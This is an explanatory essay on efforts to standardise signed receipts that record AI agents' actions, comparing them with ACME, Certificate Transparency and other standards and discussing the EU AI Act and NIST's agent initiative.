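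Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free web certificates, started from a similar position. Its staff helped write ACME, the protocol websites use to request certificates automatically, and when Let's Encrypt opened in 2015, it ran the only large service that used ACME. Because the protocol was public, outside developers wrote dozens of client programs. An IETF group revised ACME and published it as RFC 8555 in 2019, and other certificate companies later offered services that worked with the same clients. Let's Encrypt had to run the old and new versions side by side until it switched off the old one in 2021.

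ACME spread because website owners got a free certificate as soon as they installed a client. Receipts offer much less to the first company that adopts them. If agent-42's operator signs receipts but the calendar service ignores them, the operator has extra work and user-123 has little new evidence. A company that sells a receipt service could make adoption easier by publishing free software for checking receipts and letting customers export everything, including the public keys, so they can switch suppliers.

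### When a draft is sold as a standard

A vendor can suggest that its product follows an IETF standard without making a false statement. SCITT is an IETF standard, so the vendor could truthfully advertise receipts that "work with the IETF's SCITT standard" even if the receipt format came from an individual draft. A customer might conclude that any auditor's software can read the receipts, when perhaps only the vendor's can.

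People with nothing to sell also call unfinished work a "standard". Infosecurity Magazine, for example, used the word for TRACE in a headline. Every Internet-Draft includes a notice that it should be cited only as "work in progress", but the notice doesn't help people who read an advertisement that never links to the draft.

Wi-Fi manufacturers faced this problem when they began selling "draft-N" routers in 2006, three years before the 802.11n standard was final. Some early models worked badly with each other. In 2007 the Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group, started testing products against one version of the draft, and buyers could look for its label. The final standard stayed compatible with that version, so the certified routers continued to work.

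Nobody runs a comparable test for agent receipts, but developers can at least label their software with the draft it follows. During the work on QUIC, each IETF draft had its own version number, which programs sent when they opened a connection, so a program written for draft 29 could not be mistaken for one that followed the final standard. TRACE records and Toraman's receipts also contain a version label, but each format defines its own. A buyer should ask the vendor for the exact file name and version of the draft, and for the name of an unrelated company whose software can check the receipts.

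### What the EU's AI Act requires

Companies would accept more of these costs if a law required verifiable records. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act comes closest, but its requirements are modest. High-risk AI systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and events that help its maker and users monitor it.

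The article sets more specific requirements only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not mention signatures, hash chains or delegation. The Act normally treats screening job applicants as high-risk, but a company that uses an agent for this could satisfy the article by recording the relevant events in an ordinary database, even one that its own administrators could edit. Agent-42 would probably not have to keep these records at all, because arranging meetings is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

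The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, also delayed the deadlines. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. A new IETF group is unlikely to finish by either date. If it started in January 2027 and took as long as SCITT, it would finish in the autumn of 2030.

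One reason for the postponement was slow progress on the technical standards meant to support the Act. The European Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that date, and in October 2025 they adopted special measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

If the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can produce such standards, although they may adopt a text from ISO. ISO's nearly complete logging standard could therefore gain this status, unlike an RFC. A company could still use signed receipts to meet the Act's requirements, but it would have to show itself that they were sufficient.

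### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. It does not require anyone to keep records.

NIST's cybersecurity centre may still help to define what companies need. In the same month, it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and asked for views on how to make agents' logs verifiable and tamper-proof, and how to connect the logged actions to a person's authorisation. The receipt drafts are meant to answer these questions. If NIST built a demonstration with several vendors' products, it would show whether their records work together. Federal agencies could later ask for such records when they buy software, which would create demand without a new law.

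### Is it too early to standardise?

Farrell argued in Vienna that the IETF should wait for others to produce a proof of concept and then decide which gaps to fill. He worried that the authorisation information that agents pass to each other is very complicated, and that nobody had shown how to handle it safely. Grace Rachmany suggested that what the proponents called fragmentation might be early experimentation.

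A standard can become outdated quickly if the protocols it relies on are still changing. Maxwell Gerber pointed out that the agentproto proponents wanted to define sessions while MCP's developers were removing them from their protocol. A standard for agent records written a year earlier might have relied on MCP's session identifier to group an agent's actions, in which case it would already have needed a revision.

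Some of the information an audit needs isn't available yet. Naveed Ihsanullah told the agentproto session that audit is only worth building if people can find out who was responsible for an agent's actions. Other groups are designing identity systems, but these give running programs credentials that expire. He asked whether anyone was working on a lasting record of an agent's owner. A receipt format can reserve a field for the owner, but the field is of little use until companies agree on how to determine who the owner is.

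The argument against delaying a standard is that companies won't wait for one. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists at least eight protocols for connecting agents, including three with the initials ACP. The Forrester analyst David Mooter told Branscombe that organisations were in a "land grab". She points out that whoever controls how agents find services can influence which services they find. Similarly, if one company's gateway became the usual way to produce receipts, that company would decide which facts a receipt contains, and auditors would build their tools around its choices.

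Record formats are also harder to replace than most protocols. Once two programs switch to a new protocol, they no longer need the old one. But an auditor may need to read a receipt years after an agent acted, and converting it to a new format would break the original signature. Companies will therefore need software that can read each private format they use now for as long as they keep the records.

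The case for waiting is strongest for the parts that depend on how agents work, such as the names of actions and the description of a delegation. The rules for turning a record into bytes, hashing it and linking it to a log depend very little on what agents can do, so the case for waiting is much weaker there. The developers who tested their software in Vienna found mismatches in this area. A group could standardise these rules first, following Ted Hardie's advice for DAWN to find out what companies already publish and use successfully, and make that interoperable.

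Somebody still has to compare the existing formats. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared approaches to agent discovery from the IETF, the Agentic AI Foundation, the mobile-phone standards body 3GPP and open-source projects, and identified gaps and conflicts between them. A similar survey of the receipt formats would give a working group a better starting point than any single company's draft.

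### Certificate Transparency: a company's design that spread

Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for web certificates, began as one company's design and is now part of almost every secure web connection. It was a response to a 2011 attack in which an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and created a false certificate for Google's websites. Somebody used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Browsers accepted the certificate because they trusted DigiNotar, and Google had no way to know it existed.

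Ben Laurie and Adam Langley of Google proposed that issuers should put every certificate in a public log. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours. The website presents the timestamp with its certificate, and the browser checks both. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they didn't request.

Laurie, Langley and Emilia Kasper published the design as RFC 6962 in June 2013. It started as an individual draft, like the receipt proposals, and no working group developed it. The RFC's status was only Experimental, but the system still spread because Google also made Chrome and could decide which certificates Chrome accepted.

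Google introduced the requirement in stages. Companies could buy an expensive type of certificate, with extra identity checks, that made Chrome display their name in the address bar. From 2015, Chrome displayed the name only if the certificate was in the logs. Later that year Google learned from the logs that Symantec, one of the largest issuers, had created test certificates for Google's domains without permission. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016. Chrome extended the rule to all issuers for certificates dated after 30 April 2018, and Apple followed that October. Firefox began enforcing a similar rule in 2025.

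An issuer that refused to take part would have sold certificates that caused warnings in the world's most popular browser. Agent records have no such gatekeeper. The closest are the services that agents call, such as airlines and calendar companies, but each would lose business if it turned away agents without receipts. A large payment network might have enough power to insist on receipts, since shops and agents both need it and it already handles disputes about who authorised a purchase.

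Google's power also made every issuer dependent on its servers. Until 2022, Chrome normally required a timestamp from at least one log run by Google, and logs run by other organisations could not replace it. A payment network that required receipts could likewise require the use of its own log.

The IETF formed a working group in 2014 to turn Certificate Transparency into a standard. The group finished in December 2021 with RFC 9162, version 2.0 of the design, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling. Like the original version, RFC 6962, it has Experimental status. Version 2.0 tidied up the data formats and fixed several weaknesses, but it was incompatible with the version that browsers, certificate issuers and logs already used. They would all have had to support both versions during a long changeover for little immediate benefit, and the major browsers stayed with RFC 6962.

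In 2024 Let's Encrypt and the engineer Filippo Valsorda introduced a cheaper way to run the logs, and they published its specification outside the IETF. The new design serves a log's contents as ordinary files. It kept the signed timestamps from RFC 6962, so websites didn't have to change anything, and browser makers have accepted logs of this kind.

This history supports the warning that private formats become hard to change early. By the time the working group finished the second version, the first was too widely used to replace, even though its inventor had helped write its successor. The history also shows that a company's format can succeed without becoming a full standard if a powerful party enforces it. The log receipts in SCITT do use RFC 9162's rules for building the tree of hashes, so any agent proposal that relies on those receipts depends on a design that browsers never adopted.
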